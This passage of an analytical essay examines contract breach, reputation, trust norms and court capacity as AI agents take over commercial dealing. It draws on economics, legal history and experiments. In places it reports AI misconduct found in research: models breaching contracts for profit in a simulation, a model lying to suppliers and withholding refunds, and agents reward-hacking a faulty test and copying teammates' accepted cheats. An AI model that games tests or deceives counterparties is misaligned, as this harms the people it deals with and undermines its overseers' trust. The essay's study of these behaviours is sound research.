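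Better monitoring should also discourage breach. If a buyer would notice a short delivery only one time in ten, the seller's expected loss is $900 instead of $9,000. A buyer's agent that checks every delivery would bring the expected loss back to $9,000, but it could also react too harshly to an honest mistake. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated only 0.3% of the time in the round after its partner defected, and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. Two such agents might end a valuable relationship over a lost parcel, while Macaulay's businessmen would have called each other to sort it out.

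Easier switching can encourage good conduct by letting a buyer credibly threaten to leave, but it also helps a seller replace a buyer it has cheated. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (2022) finds that letting players opt out can produce almost full cooperation. *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, by Khodarinova and Webb, finds that the option helps if the payoff from being alone is neither too high nor too low.

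### Replacement depends on everyone else

The figure of $1,710 assumes that a new buyer will immediately deal with the seller on the same terms as the old one. That is plausible only while strangers can generally trust each other. If breach is common, a cautious new buyer will start with small orders. Suppose that, after the two months without sales, the seller makes only half its usual profit for five months. Losing the old buyer would then cost about $3,200, more than the $3,000 in compensation, so the seller would rather pay and keep the buyer.

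Breach elsewhere can therefore make an existing partner more valuable, but existing partners become less valuable if they become unreliable too. If there is a 30% chance each month that the buyer will end the relationship by breaching, δ falls from 0.9 to 0.63. The relationship would then be worth only about $1,700, even if the seller could never replace the buyer. Each agent's incentive to perform thus depends on how many others breach and whether they breach against strangers or established partners.

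Ghosh and Ray model a market in which people can always leave a partner and strangers know nothing about each other's past. Cooperation survives only if people lose something by starting again with someone new, since otherwise a cheat could move from one victim to the next. A norm of starting small can create that loss. A norm of never cooperating is also stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to trust.

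*The Formation of Cooperative Relationships* (Kranton 1996) describes a weakness in starting small. A new pair would rather skip the cautious phase as long as everyone else insists on it, but if every pair skips it, a party that breaches loses nothing by starting again with someone new. Enough uncertainty about the new partner removes the temptation, because a small first order is then a useful test. *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows* (Ghosh and Ray 1995) reaches the odd conclusion that short-sighted people make cooperation possible, since they give everyone else a reason to be careful with strangers. If AI agents could quickly convince each other of their good intentions but had no reliable record of each other's past conduct, they might skip the test, and breach would again have little consequence.

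### Would long-lived agents cooperate more?

One optimistic argument is that AI agents would keep their contracts better than people do, because software need not retire, forget or grow impatient. An agent with δ = 0.99 would value the $1,000-a-month relationship at $99,000, and complete records would leave few breaches unnoticed. Under the condition above, the agent should perform in many cases where a person would not.

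The argument depends on agents behaving consistently for a long time, but firms often replace their models. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. After an upgrade, the firm still bears the loss if a partner leaves, but its partners can infer less about the new agent from how the previous one behaved.

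Not all models cooperate more with a lasting partner. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner than with changing ones, but most of the small open models tested either cooperated at high rates in both cases or cooperated more when partners changed. The stronger models in ContractSim breached less when told they would deal with the same party again, so a principal who wants an agent to protect a relationship may need to say so.

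Records are less of a problem within one relationship because each side can keep its own. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may choose what to remember, or that their preferences may change during a relationship. They also discuss agents that can read each other's source code. Such agents could in theory cooperate even in a single encounter, which would solve the problem of the last order. But each principal would have to disclose its agent's program and instructions, prove that the agent was using them, and leave them unchanged until performance was due.

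The weakest premise is that AI agents give heavy weight to the future. That weight depends largely on what their principals ask for. An agent judged by this month's profit has little reason to protect next year's orders, and a firm that expects to be insolvent by spring has few future orders to protect.

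## Reputation among parties who rarely meet twice

A machine-part seller who can replace a lost customer within two months stands to lose only $1,710 by breaching. If every other potential customer heard of the breach and refused to buy, the seller would lose the full $9,000 that its future sales are worth, even if it never dealt with the same buyer twice. Reputation in this sense is information that lets strangers punish a past breach. Unlike retaliation between two parties, it relies on people who did not suffer the breach, so they have to find out about it and need a reason to act on it.

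Not every buyer has to refuse. Suppose the seller meets a new buyer each month, and half the buyers check its record and refuse to deal. The seller then loses an average of $500 a month, or $4,500 in all, which equals its gain from selling to the $14,500 bidder without paying compensation.

### Punishment by strangers

A community can in theory enforce promises without keeping any records. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example in which cooperation lasts even though each member knows only their own experience. In such arrangements, anyone whose partner cheats starts cheating too, so distrust spreads, and the prospect of a general collapse deters the first breach. If 1,000 traders paired off at random each round, one breach would spread cheating to most of them in about ten rounds.

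The weakness is that an honest mistake has the same effect as a deliberate breach. Even the compliant program in ContractSim broke 2.8% of its contracts when acting as caterer. At a similar error rate, a large market would soon collapse.

Kandori's other main result, which is more practical, is that a community can sustain any arrangement that benefits everyone if each member carries a label that changes in a set way with their conduct. In small groups, members' own knowledge of each other can replace labels. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, observe that the threat of exclusion is powerful where members can see accurately what each person has done. They mention the medieval Maghribi traders. According to the economic historian Avner Greif, members of this merchant coalition would not hire an overseas agent who had cheated any other member.

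A reputation label helps only if it stays with the trader and other people can see it. They also have to agree on what counts as a breach and be willing to turn down profitable business from a trader with a bad label.

### A judge with no power to punish

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) shows how a private judge could supply the label cheaply. For a fee, a trader can ask the judge whether a prospective partner has any unpaid judgments. If one of them then cheats in the trade, the other can appeal, at a further cost, and the judge awards damages. Nobody can force the cheat to pay, but the judge records any unpaid award, and other traders then refuse to deal honestly with the debtor. Only traders who enquired beforehand may appeal, which gives each a selfish reason to check rather than leave it to others.

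Suppose the seller earns $1,000 from a different buyer each month, gives next month's profit a weight of 0.9 as before, and pays $100 for each enquiry. Its future trade is then worth 9 × $900 = $8,100, and the system keeps it honest if

gain from cheating ≤ cost of paying the award ≤ value of future trade.

If the award cost more than $8,100, the seller would rather leave the market than pay. The award must also exceed the buyer's cost of appealing, or the buyer won't take the breach to the judge. These conditions can hold even when the temptation to cheat is strong. In one of the paper's examples, cheating pays seven times as much as an honest trade and enquiries use up a third of honest profits, yet traders still behave honestly if they give the next trade 0.9 times as much weight as the current one.

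In this model cheating always wastes money, so the award is meant to prevent it altogether. If the judge awarded expectation damages instead, the seller could accept $14,500, pay the buyer $3,000 and keep a clean record, because the judge records only unpaid awards. The record would stay clean even if the buyer had lost $5,000 but could prove only $3,000. A customer owed a $5 refund would not appeal at all. A record like this therefore misses many of the same losses as the courts do.

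Milgrom and colleagues drew on the trade fairs of medieval Champagne, but the history may not support them. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) argue in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* that public courts enforced contracts there. The counts of Champagne appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Some researchers also doubt that a uniform merchant law existed as a legal code, according to Truth on the Market's *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*. Private records could still be enough under the model's conditions, but the fairs are poor evidence that they were enough in practice.

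### Diamonds and cotton

*Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) describes the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which then had 2,000 members. The club posted each applicant's photograph for ten days so that members could object, and kept new members on probation for two years. Members had to take disputes with each other to the club's own arbitrators. People who traded for a company did not have limited liability, and a visiting dealer needed a member to guarantee his debts. These rules made it hard for a dealer to escape a bad reputation by trading under a new name.

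The club kept arbitration judgments secret as long as the loser paid promptly. As with the private judge, there was then no public record of the breach, although dealers also gossiped. Richman, in *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, reports that trust among diamond merchants has since eroded and that they have lost confidence in the industry's arbitration.

American cotton merchants and textile mills do not treat paying damages as enough to excuse a breach. One merchant told Bernstein (2001), for *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, that "you do not just breach and pay". Bernstein found that the industry's arbitrators award little more than the difference between the contract price and the market price, so a mill whose looms stand idle recovers nothing for the lost production. She argues that traders would breach far too often if they considered only that award. They don't, because a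 trader who breaks a contract gets a bad reputation even after paying.

One merchant in this trade said that people hear of most serious breaches within a day, and trade associations have sent circulars naming firms that refused to arbitrate or to pay an award. Three banks financed most of the business of all but the largest merchants, and a merchant's reputation affected the interest rate it paid. Until 1920 the awards had no legal force, so the associations could enforce them only through expulsion and damage to a firm's reputation. This trade provides stronger evidence for private enforcement than the Champagne fairs do.

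Cotton traders also have unusually clear rules about what counts as a breach. The rules for sales to mills use the word "reasonable" only once, and the Memphis exchange's arbitrators took 39 days on average to decide a case. AI agents could adopt similar standard terms, and probably would need to. Some of the breaches in ContractSim came from misread contracts, and a record that counted every disagreement about wording as a breach would be a poor measure of honesty.

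A cotton merchant that finds a better use for its cotton can ask the mill to renegotiate, and mills often agree. If the mill refuses, a merchant that values its reputation delivers. The machine-part seller could likewise pay the buyer for a release, and the part would still go to the higher bidder. This takes some haggling, but the buyer gets to decide whether money is an adequate substitute.

### New names for old sellers

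Both trades depend on people who cannot easily change their identities. An AI agent can be a new account its principal set up this morning. Friedman and Resnick studied what happens when people can change their names freely in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999). Anyone with a bad record can come back as a newcomer, so a community that treats newcomers well gives everyone a reason to cheat and start again.

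The remedy in their model is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment until they have a record worth keeping. Card collectors who traded online did something similar by making the person without a reputation send their card first. Suppose a fraction α of the participants leaves each round and new ones replace them. In a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, the best achievable average payoff, as a share of full cooperation, is close to

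1 − α/(2 − α).

This comes to about 95% if 10% leave each round, and about 89% if 20% leave. Friedman and Resnick prove that no arrangement does significantly better. They also conclude that letting newcomers start with small orders wastes more than having them pay dues to established members, because the established members benefit from the dues.

The estimated 5% loss from anonymity applies only to communities in which less than 30% of the participants leave each round. An agent that a firm creates for one purchase and then deletes would not stay long enough to earn back its dues. It would always trade as a newcomer unless its principal lent it a reputation.

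An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich firm might keep out a poor one. Friedman and Resnick prefer identifiers that each person can obtain only once per market. In their illustration, the applicant seals a new pseudonym in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity and signs the outside without opening it. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the pseudonym, which the applicant can then use in the market. The intermediary knows that this person has an identifier but not which one. Cryptography can do the same electronically.

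This works better for people than for businesses. A person has only one legal identity, but an owner can form several companies and request an identifier for each. The diamond club's rule against limited liability addressed that problem by holding the individual trader responsible.

### Whose reputation is it?

A human trader's record of past dealings mostly stays with that person. An AI agent's record could attach to its account, the model it runs on, the model's developer or the principal it acts for, and the account is the easiest of these to replace.

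Attaching the record to the model creates a different problem. Suppose 1,000 similar firms use the same model, and one of them breaches to gain $4,500. If buyers respond by avoiding the model, and its users together lose $9,000 of future profit, the firm that breached loses only about $9 of that. The other 999 firms bear the rest, though they had no part in the breach. Every firm using the model therefore has almost no reason to hold back from a similar breach.

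The model's record would still be of some use to the other party. As a customer in ContractSim, GPT-5.6 Sol breached far more often than Claude Opus 5, so a caterer would want to know which one it was dealing with. But extra instructions greatly reduced breach, so a caterer who knew the model but not the principal's instructions would know only part of what determines the agent's conduct.

An AI developer might have a reason to discipline its users if it lost sales whenever they breached contracts. Greif argued that medieval merchants similarly relied on a "community responsibility system", though Edwards and Ogilvie do not think it governed the Champagne fairs. If a merchant defaulted abroad and his home court would not compensate the victim, the victim's court seized the goods of other merchants from the same town. This gave the town a reason to punish its own defaulters. An AI developer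 could suspend the worst offenders, but it would have to monitor its customers' contracts and judge their disputes. It could do little about models that anyone can download and modify.

The record most naturally belongs with the principal, who sets the agent's goals and keeps the profit. Hadfield and Koh consider requiring every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or organisation that is responsible for everything the agent does. They point out that the law seldom holds people liable for acts they could not have foreseen or prevented, and that a principal who tells an agent only to make a million dollars may foresee very little. Alternatively, they suggest making the agent a legal person, with assets a court could seize. The record could then follow the agent, but a principal could abandon an agent with a bad record and fund a new one, unless the law also linked the two.

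### When good sellers breach too

A record helps buyers only if good and bad sellers have different records. Suppose half of all sellers are careful and break 2% of their contracts, always by accident, while the other half are opportunists who break 30% and pay as little as they can. A buyer who checks a seller's last ten contracts will find at least one breach for 18% of careful sellers and 97% of opportunists, so a seller with at least one breach has about an 84% chance of being an opportunist.

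Now suppose the careful sellers adopt a policy of efficient breach. They break 20% of their contracts, always for a much better bid and with full compensation. At least one breach now appears in 89% of their records, and the chance that a seller with a breach is an opportunist falls to 52%. The careful sellers compensate the buyers whose contracts they break, but they also make it harder for all buyers to recognise the sellers who don't compensate, and no single seller bears much of that harm.

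A better record would show whether the seller paid, how quickly and how much. This would separate the two groups again as long as the payments covered the real losses. But courts find those losses hard to measure, and a buyer who reports its own loss has a reason to exaggerate.

Buyers would also read the same record differently. A dealer who wants a part only to resell it may consider a seller reliable if it always pays damages promptly when it doesn't deliver. A factory that has to stop production without the part wouldn't consider that seller reliable, because it needs the part itself. A single reliability score would mislead one of them, so the record would have to list deliveries and payments separately.

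### The case for better records

Machine-readable records could make reputation much stronger. Most buyers know little about a distant supplier, and investigating one before a small order is rarely worth a manager's time. A buyer's agent could check every past delivery before each purchase and report any late delivery afterwards. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to reduce the cost of verifying identities and enforcing commitments, and to make negotiation worthwhile even for small purchases.

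A public record of breaches could help most where firms expect to pay little in court for breaking a contract. Suppose a firm with annual profits of $2 million withholds 10,000 refunds of $5 each. It gains $50,000, and nobody sues. But if its refund record were public and drove away customers who provide 5% of its profits, it would lose $100,000 a year. Reporting a missing refund would take a customer's agent almost no effort, so the record could include breaches that never reach a court or a private judge.

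The necessary systems are still at an early stage. In September 2025, Hadfield and Koh wrote that AI agents lacked the identity and registration systems that people and companies take for granted. Shahidi and colleagues discuss two partial answers: government digital identities and the World Foundation's iris scan, which shows that someone is a unique human. Both identify people, so somebody would still have to link each agent to the person or firm behind it. Platforms can require users to log in, but a user banned for misusing an agent can open another account.

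Experience with people suggests how others might manipulate the records. Friedman and Resnick describe an eBay seller who made a mistake, then sent the buyer a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked them not to leave a negative comment. The buyer had no complaint about the money, but staying silent would have kept later buyers from learning about the mistake. eBay's founder had to urge users to post negative feedback when a seller deserved it, apparently because they feared the seller would post negative feedback about them in return. An agent would feel no embarrassment about complaining, but its principal might still accept a payment and tell it to keep quiet.

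Agents might also falsify records or buy them. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 model by the economist Harry Pei in which traders can manipulate their records. In the model, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived traders but can sometimes survive among those with moderately long lives, so long-lived software may not deal honestly. Hadfield and Koh also ask whether agents should be able to sell their records to each other. An opportunist could then buy a good reputation and exploit it to commit a few large breaches. Cotton traders prevent a similar problem by forbidding either side to transfer a contract, so the firm whose reputation secured the deal has to carry it out.

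Even an accurate record has no effect unless buyers act on it, and an agent told to find the lowest price may not. Some agents are also careless about whom they pay, as Claude Opus 4.8 was with fraudulent wholesalers in Andon Labs' tests. A more careful agent might still buy from a seller with a bad record if the price was low enough, as some cotton mills do when they buy at a discount from merchants whom other mills avoid. The seller then loses only the discount instead of all its trade. A discount of $300 a month would cost the machine-part seller $2,700 in all, too little to deter a breach worth $4,500.

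## Trust and the norm that promises are kept

A seller that would gain $4,500 from a breach and lose $2,700 in later discounts has no selfish reason to deliver, yet many human sellers would deliver anyway. Buyers can therefore trust a seller for different reasons, which *Trust and the Law* (2022) finds in separate branches of economics. Research on organisations explains how selfish parties come to trust each other through repeated dealing, while behavioural economics studies the psychological and social motives for being trustworthy. Trust that rests on incentives disappears when the incentives do, as with the last order or a refund too small to sue over. A norm of performance, meaning a shared expectation that people keep promises even when breaking them would be profitable, matters most in those cases.

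Economic analysis of contract law often leaves this norm out by assuming that people obey legal rules only as far as they fear sanctions. *Economic Analysis of Contract Law from the Internal Point of View* examines what changes without that assumption, which seems wrong about most people. Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *Demand for Breach*, tested it with real money at the University of Pennsylvania. One player promised to split $12 equally if an anonymous partner first gave up a smaller sum. Once the partner had done so, the promisor got an unexpected offer to spend $10 of the money on a second task that paid between $11 and $30. Taking the offer left the partner with $2 instead of $6. Among the promisors, 18.6% would break the deal for any profit, and 27.9% would keep it even at the highest payout. The rest would break it only if the payout was high enough.

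The partner got no compensation for the lost $4, so the game is closer to a breach for which the law makes the promisor pay little than to an efficient breach. If the promisors had left the decision to agents told only to earn as much as possible, each agent would have broken the deal at every price, unless its training gave it some other reason to perform. The restraint shown by about four fifths of the promisors would have disappeared without anyone changing their mind about promises. It is less clear whether the norm would also weaken among people who still make their own decisions, either because agents put a price on every duty or because people see others breaching.

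### Fines for late parents

The best-known evidence that a price can weaken a duty comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. For *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late pick-ups at the centres for 20 weeks. The parents' contract gave a closing time of four o'clock but did not say what would happen if they came later, and in practice a teacher waited with the child. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected ten or more minutes late. They withdrew the fine at the start of the seventeenth week. The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre per week.

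| Centres | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and conclude that they cannot rule out either with their data. The first is that parents learned something from the fine. Before it, a parent who was often late might have feared a serious consequence, such as the child's expulsion. Parents inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen, and they still knew this after the centres withdrew the fine. The second is that the fine changed a norm. Parents had thought the waiting teacher was doing them a favour, which they shouldn't abuse, and came to think she was providing a service that they could buy as often as they liked.

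Either effect could occur with contracts. Most people don't know the legal rules on breach and assume that the rules match their own moral views. An agent that tells its principal that a breach will probably cost $900 gives much the same kind of information as the notice at the day-care centre. The principal might then breach more readily without thinking any less of promises. If the principal had been too afraid of lawsuits, some of the additional breaches could even be efficient, but not where the other side's loss is far above $900.

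Later evidence on fines is mixed. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) found the same result in ten centres and, by recording each family separately, showed that lateness rose most among families that had often been late before the fine. But when other researchers described the day-care situation to people in an online survey, fines reduced lateness, and the effect ended when the fine did. A French city that fined late parents also did not get the Haifa result. The city based the fine on the length of the delay and the parents' income, explained the trouble that lateness caused staff, and could exclude a child as a last resort. A small flat fine may be most likely to backfire when it comes with no explanation and no threat of a harsher penalty. A low legal price looks much like that to a principal who hears about it from an agent.

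### Blame for breach and the effect of a clause

People usually disapprove more of breaking a contract than of collecting a child late. Wilkinson-Ryan and Baron (2009) studied how people judge breach using web questionnaires in *Moral Judgment and Moral Heuristics in Breach of Contract*. Respondents set higher damages against someone who breached for a better offer than against someone who breached to avoid a loss, and thought the first should feel guiltier. They were also more punitive towards a deliberate breach than towards carelessness that caused an identical loss, and less punitive when they set the damages before any breach had happened. The machine-part seller who takes the $14,500 is therefore the kind of breacher people blame most, although a court would award the same $3,000 if the seller had breached because its costs rose.

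These attitudes also affect what people say they would do themselves. *Are all contractual obligations created equal?* finds in three experimental surveys that moral commitments, social norms and motivated reasoning (finding arguments for what one already wants to do), as well as cost, influence whether people choose to perform a contract. This challenges the view that people perform only when paying damages would cost more.

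Stating the damages for breach in a contract makes people more willing to breach it, and it had the same effect on AI models giving advice. Wilkinson-Ryan (2010), in *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?*, asked people for the smallest gain that would make them break a hypothetical contract. Those who read a contract with a liquidated-damages clause were more willing to breach than those who read that "the law of contracts" would determine the damages. Seiler (2017), in *Do Liquidated Damages Clauses Affect Strategic Mortgage Default Morality?*, reports that this first experiment had 99 participants, 72 of them women. In a further experiment, people preferred to breach a contract with a penalty clause even though it cost them more.

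Both parties have agreed to the clause, so each knows what the other expects, and someone who breaches and pays can feel that they have respected the agreement. Wilkinson-Ryan therefore does not conclude that the clause corrupts people. On this reading, a price weakens the duty only where the parties have accepted the price. The experiments don't show whether people who often use such clauses become more willing to break contracts that have none.

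Seiler's experiment suggests that a clause in a mortgage contract has limited power to excuse default. The clause made people more inclined to see the borrower's promise as a promise to perform or pay. But when the borrower could afford the payments and stopped anyway, people's disapproval far outweighed the clause's effect. The remedies that courts offer by default may also influence moral views. In an experiment reported in *How Law Frames Moral Intuitions*, people's moral evaluations and willingness to bargain depended strongly on whether specific performance was available. This gives some support to Shiffrin's worry that the law of remedies affects how people regard promises, though not necessarily in the direction she fears.

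### Courts that enforce some contracts

Enforcement can also affect how much people gain by being trustworthy. Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001), in *More Order with Less Law*, studied a game in which one party must decide whether to enter a contract without knowing whether the other will perform. In their model and laboratory experiment, people performed more often when the chance of enforcement was high or low than when it was in between.

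Suppose, for example, that a buyer gains $3,000 if the seller performs or a court enforces the contract, and otherwise loses $3,000. With a 10% chance of enforcement, dealing with a seller who is certain to breach would cost the buyer $2,400 on average. The buyer therefore looks for a seller it can trust, and trustworthy sellers get more business. With a 50% chance, the buyer breaks even with the same dishonest seller and has less reason to be careful. Dishonest sellers then get contracts as easily as honest ones and profit from breaking them, unless the penalty is large. When the chance of enforcement is close to 100%, breach no longer pays, so the seller's character hardly matters.

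Enforcement of small commercial claims is neither certain nor absent, but a laboratory game can't show whether it falls in the harmful range. The result still suggests that a modest improvement in enforcement could backfire by making buyers less careful. Better courts also may not make up for a loss of trust. In *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) argue that trust and enforcement are complements, meaning that each does more good where the other is stronger. If so, a fall in trust would make the courts less useful.

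### Homeowners who know a defaulter

American mortgages provide evidence on whether breach spreads. In a strategic default, homeowners who can afford their payments stop making them because the house is worth less than the loan. *Moral and Social Constraints to Strategic Default on Mortgages* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2009) used a survey to study who would do this. People who considered default immoral were 77% less likely to say they would do it, other things being equal, while people who knew someone who had defaulted were 82% more likely to say so. People were also more willing to default in ZIP codes with a higher share of foreclosures, but their moral views did not change with that share. The paper concludes that defaults were probably contagious because each one reduced the stigma of the next.

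Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales later changed their explanation. In *The Determinants of Attitudes towards Strategic Defaults in Mortgages* (2013), they conclude that knowing a strategic defaulter matters because it conveys information about the chance of being sued. If that is right, people can keep their moral views and still default more often once they learn that a lawsuit is unlikely. If AI agents breached thousands of small duties and rarely faced a claim, people could learn this quickly.

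The surveys measured only what people said they would do, and people who know defaulters may differ in other ways from people who don't. Seiler also found that people's stated moral views on default differed from those his experiment revealed. Even so, the norm seems strong enough to cost people a significant amount of money. Wilkinson-Ryan reports that in one of her earlier studies, most respondents would tolerate walking away from a mortgage only after the house had lost about half its value.

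### How breach by machines could spread to people

Many people cooperate only if others do. In experiments where members of a group can pay into a common fund that benefits everyone, many give more when they expect the others to give more. Economists call these people conditional cooperators. If firms also keep contracts only when others do, breach by AI agents could make firms run by people less reliable too.

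Suppose that when a breach would pay, 30% of human firms perform regardless, 10% always breach, and the other 60% perform only if enough of the market does, with thresholds spread evenly from 40% to 80%. With only human firms in the market, 90% perform, which is enough for all the conditional firms. If agents that always breach take over 10% of the contracts, overall performance falls to 81% and the human firms carry on as before. If the agents take over 20%, it falls to 72%, which is too low for a fifth of the conditional firms. Those firms start to breach, which lowers performance further and leads more firms to breach, until performance among human firms has fallen from 90% to the 30% that perform regardless.

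The collapse depends on these particular numbers. If the conditional firms' requirements were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, performance among human firms would start at 75% and fall only to about 58% when agents handled a fifth of the contracts.

Some parts of this argument have evidence behind them. ContractSim showed that models often breach when breach is profitable, at least if nobody tells them not to. The common-fund experiments and, less directly, the mortgage surveys suggest that people's conduct depends on what they think others do. But the argument also requires people to notice the machines' breaches, and a missing $5 refund or an unreported duplicate shipment is easy to overlook. People must then take the breach as a sign of how traders behave, when they could just as well blame faulty software. None of these studies tested which they would do. It is also an inference that people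 who became more willing to breach would do so at work, where they answer to colleagues and customers.

### Cheating among AI agents

Rule-breaking can also spread between AI agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six models. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test demanded a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, so an honest agent could either submit correct code and fail or report that the task was impossible. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

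Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Copying remained common even when cheats were penalised or rejected. In one experiment, it fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. In another, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated.

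Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread must depend heavily on the task.

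Cheating on a programming task is only an analogy for breach of contract. The agents had no honest way to pass the test, whereas a seller can usually deliver, and no counterparty lost money when they cheated. A teammate's cheat showed them code that worked, which Vaid suggests may be part of the reason they copied it, but an agent needs no such demonstration to withhold a payment. Agents that work for rival firms will also seldom see each other's records. The analogy is closer within a single firm whose agents share a memory. A note in that memory that a withheld refund drew no complaint would be much like a record of an accepted cheat.

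Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and began with a planted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a planted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But the same model lied to suppliers and refused customers their refunds in Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation, so a model's honesty about code may be a poor predictor of how it treats civil duties.

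### Commercial customs and separate norms for machines

Much of the human evidence concerns parents, homeowners and volunteers in experiments, while many of the contracts that AI agents handle will be between businesses. The legal scholar Steve Walt argues that experiments on liquidated damages support conclusions only about a restricted range of choices. Businesses already treat many duties as ones they can pay to get out of, as Macaulay found with cancelled orders. Where that is the custom, an agent that cancels and pays breaks no norm, so it gives nobody a reason to think less of promises. The cotton merchants Bernstein studied were stricter, but under either custom it would be unacceptable for an agent to breach and wait to see whether anyone sued.

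People may also hold machines to separate norms. Wilkinson-Ryan and Baron found that people's judgments of a breach depend especially on what they think the breacher intended, and a buyer may see no intention behind an agent's failure to deliver. If the human firms in the numerical example ignored breaches by machines when judging how others behave, 90% of them would keep performing.

Separate norms could also make people less scrupulous towards machines. Seiler describes a survey by Wilkinson-Ryan in which 153 people were more willing to default on lenders that had behaved badly, although the difference was statistically significant only when the same people judged both kinds of lender. If an agent kept leaving a supplier's invoices unpaid, the supplier might likewise feel free to cheat the agent's principal while dealing honestly with everyone else. Firms whose agents break contracts would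 then bear much of the cost of those breaches.

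## How much breach courts can handle

When fewer people keep promises voluntarily, their counterparties have to rely more on the courts. Damages deter breach only if a court would hear the victim's claim, or if the breaching party expects it to and settles. All the victims compete for the same judges and courtrooms, so the damages a party can expect to pay depend partly on how many others are breaching. An agent that breaches when the courts are full slightly lowers the expected damages for everyone else who breaches, and it has no reason to take that into account.

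### The tipping point

Suppose 1,000 sellers have one contract each, and the courts can hear 100 claims. A seller gains $1,000 by breaching. Every victim sues, and the seller loses $5,000 if a court hears the claim. When more than 100 victims sue, the courts choose 100 claims at random and never reach the others. If *n* sellers breach, each can expect to pay

$5,000 × min(1, 100/*n*).

| Sellers who breach | Chance that a court hears the claim | Expected payment | Expected result of breaching |
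|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or fewer | 100% | $5,000 | −$4,000 |
| 250 | 40% | $2,000 | −$1,000 |
| 500 | 20% | $1,000 | $0 |
| 1,000 | 10% | $500 | +$500 |

If everyone else performs, a seller loses $4,000 by breaching, so it performs too. If everyone else breaches, it gains $500 by breaching too. Universal performance and universal breach are therefore both stable under the same law, with the same sellers and courts. Breaching is more profitable than performing only above the tipping point of 500 breaches.

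Courts would need capacity for more than 200 claims to make breach unprofitable even if every seller breached. If sellers believed the courts had that capacity, they would all perform, and the courts would hear no claims. A government that set court budgets by caseload might well cut the unused capacity as waste.

Sellers who perform out of principle also limit the load on the courts. If 60% of the 1,000 sellers would never breach, there can be at most 400 breaches, and the sellers who breach lose money by it. Suppose that delegation to profit-seeking agents cuts that share to 30%. Up to 700 sellers might now breach, and if they all did, each would expect to pay only $714. None of them would then gain by performing instead, although nothing about the courts has changed.

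The example is exaggerated in one respect, because real courts usually make claimants wait instead of turning them away. Delay alone reduces the cost of damages to the seller slowly. At 8% annual interest, a $5,000 payment would have to be delayed about 21 years to cost the seller the equivalent of $1,000 today. But some victims give up while they wait, and some sellers go out of business. If a fifth of the pending claims also lapsed each year, breach would be profitable once the wait exceeded about five years and four months.

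### Borrower runs

*Financial Contracting with Enforcement Externalities* (Drozd and Serrano-Padial, 2018) models business loans using the same formula for the chance of enforcement. An enforcement externality is the effect that one borrower's default has on lenders' ability to collect from others. In the model, borrowers privately learn how well their projects have done, then decide whether to repay. Some can't repay, and some have done so well that they would always lose by defaulting. The rest decide based on how likely they think enforcement is.

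Suppose a third of borrowers can't repay, and the courts can handle cases against a sixth of all borrowers. If only those who can't repay default, the courts reach half of the defaulters. If everyone defaults, they reach a sixth. Borrowers who would repay if the chance of being taken to court were a half, but not if it were a sixth, could either repay or default, depending on what they expect each other to do.

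Game theorists can predict which outcome will occur by assuming that each party has slightly different information about the courts. As these differences become very small, a party on the borderline between performing and breaching acts as though every possible number of breaches were equally likely. In the court example, the expected payment averaged over those possibilities is about $1,650, which is more than the $1,000 gain from breaching, so sellers perform. If capacity fell from 100 claims, they would keep performing until it reached about 50, and then nearly all would breach.

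Drozd and Serrano-Padial find a similar jump even though the borrowers in their model differ from one another. Some borrowers have more reason to default than others. The rest expect them to default and use up the courts' capacity, so they default as well. When the model is fitted to American data, lenders use about 83% of enforcement capacity in normal times, which is close enough to the threshold that even a small loss of capacity reduces lending.

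A lender's own funds can run out in much the same way. *Borrower runs* (Bond and Rai, 2009) studies microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor people with little collateral. Borrowers repay mainly so that they can get another loan. If they expect so many others to default that the lender will fail, they lose that reason to repay and default too. A lender with more money of its own is less likely to suffer such a run.

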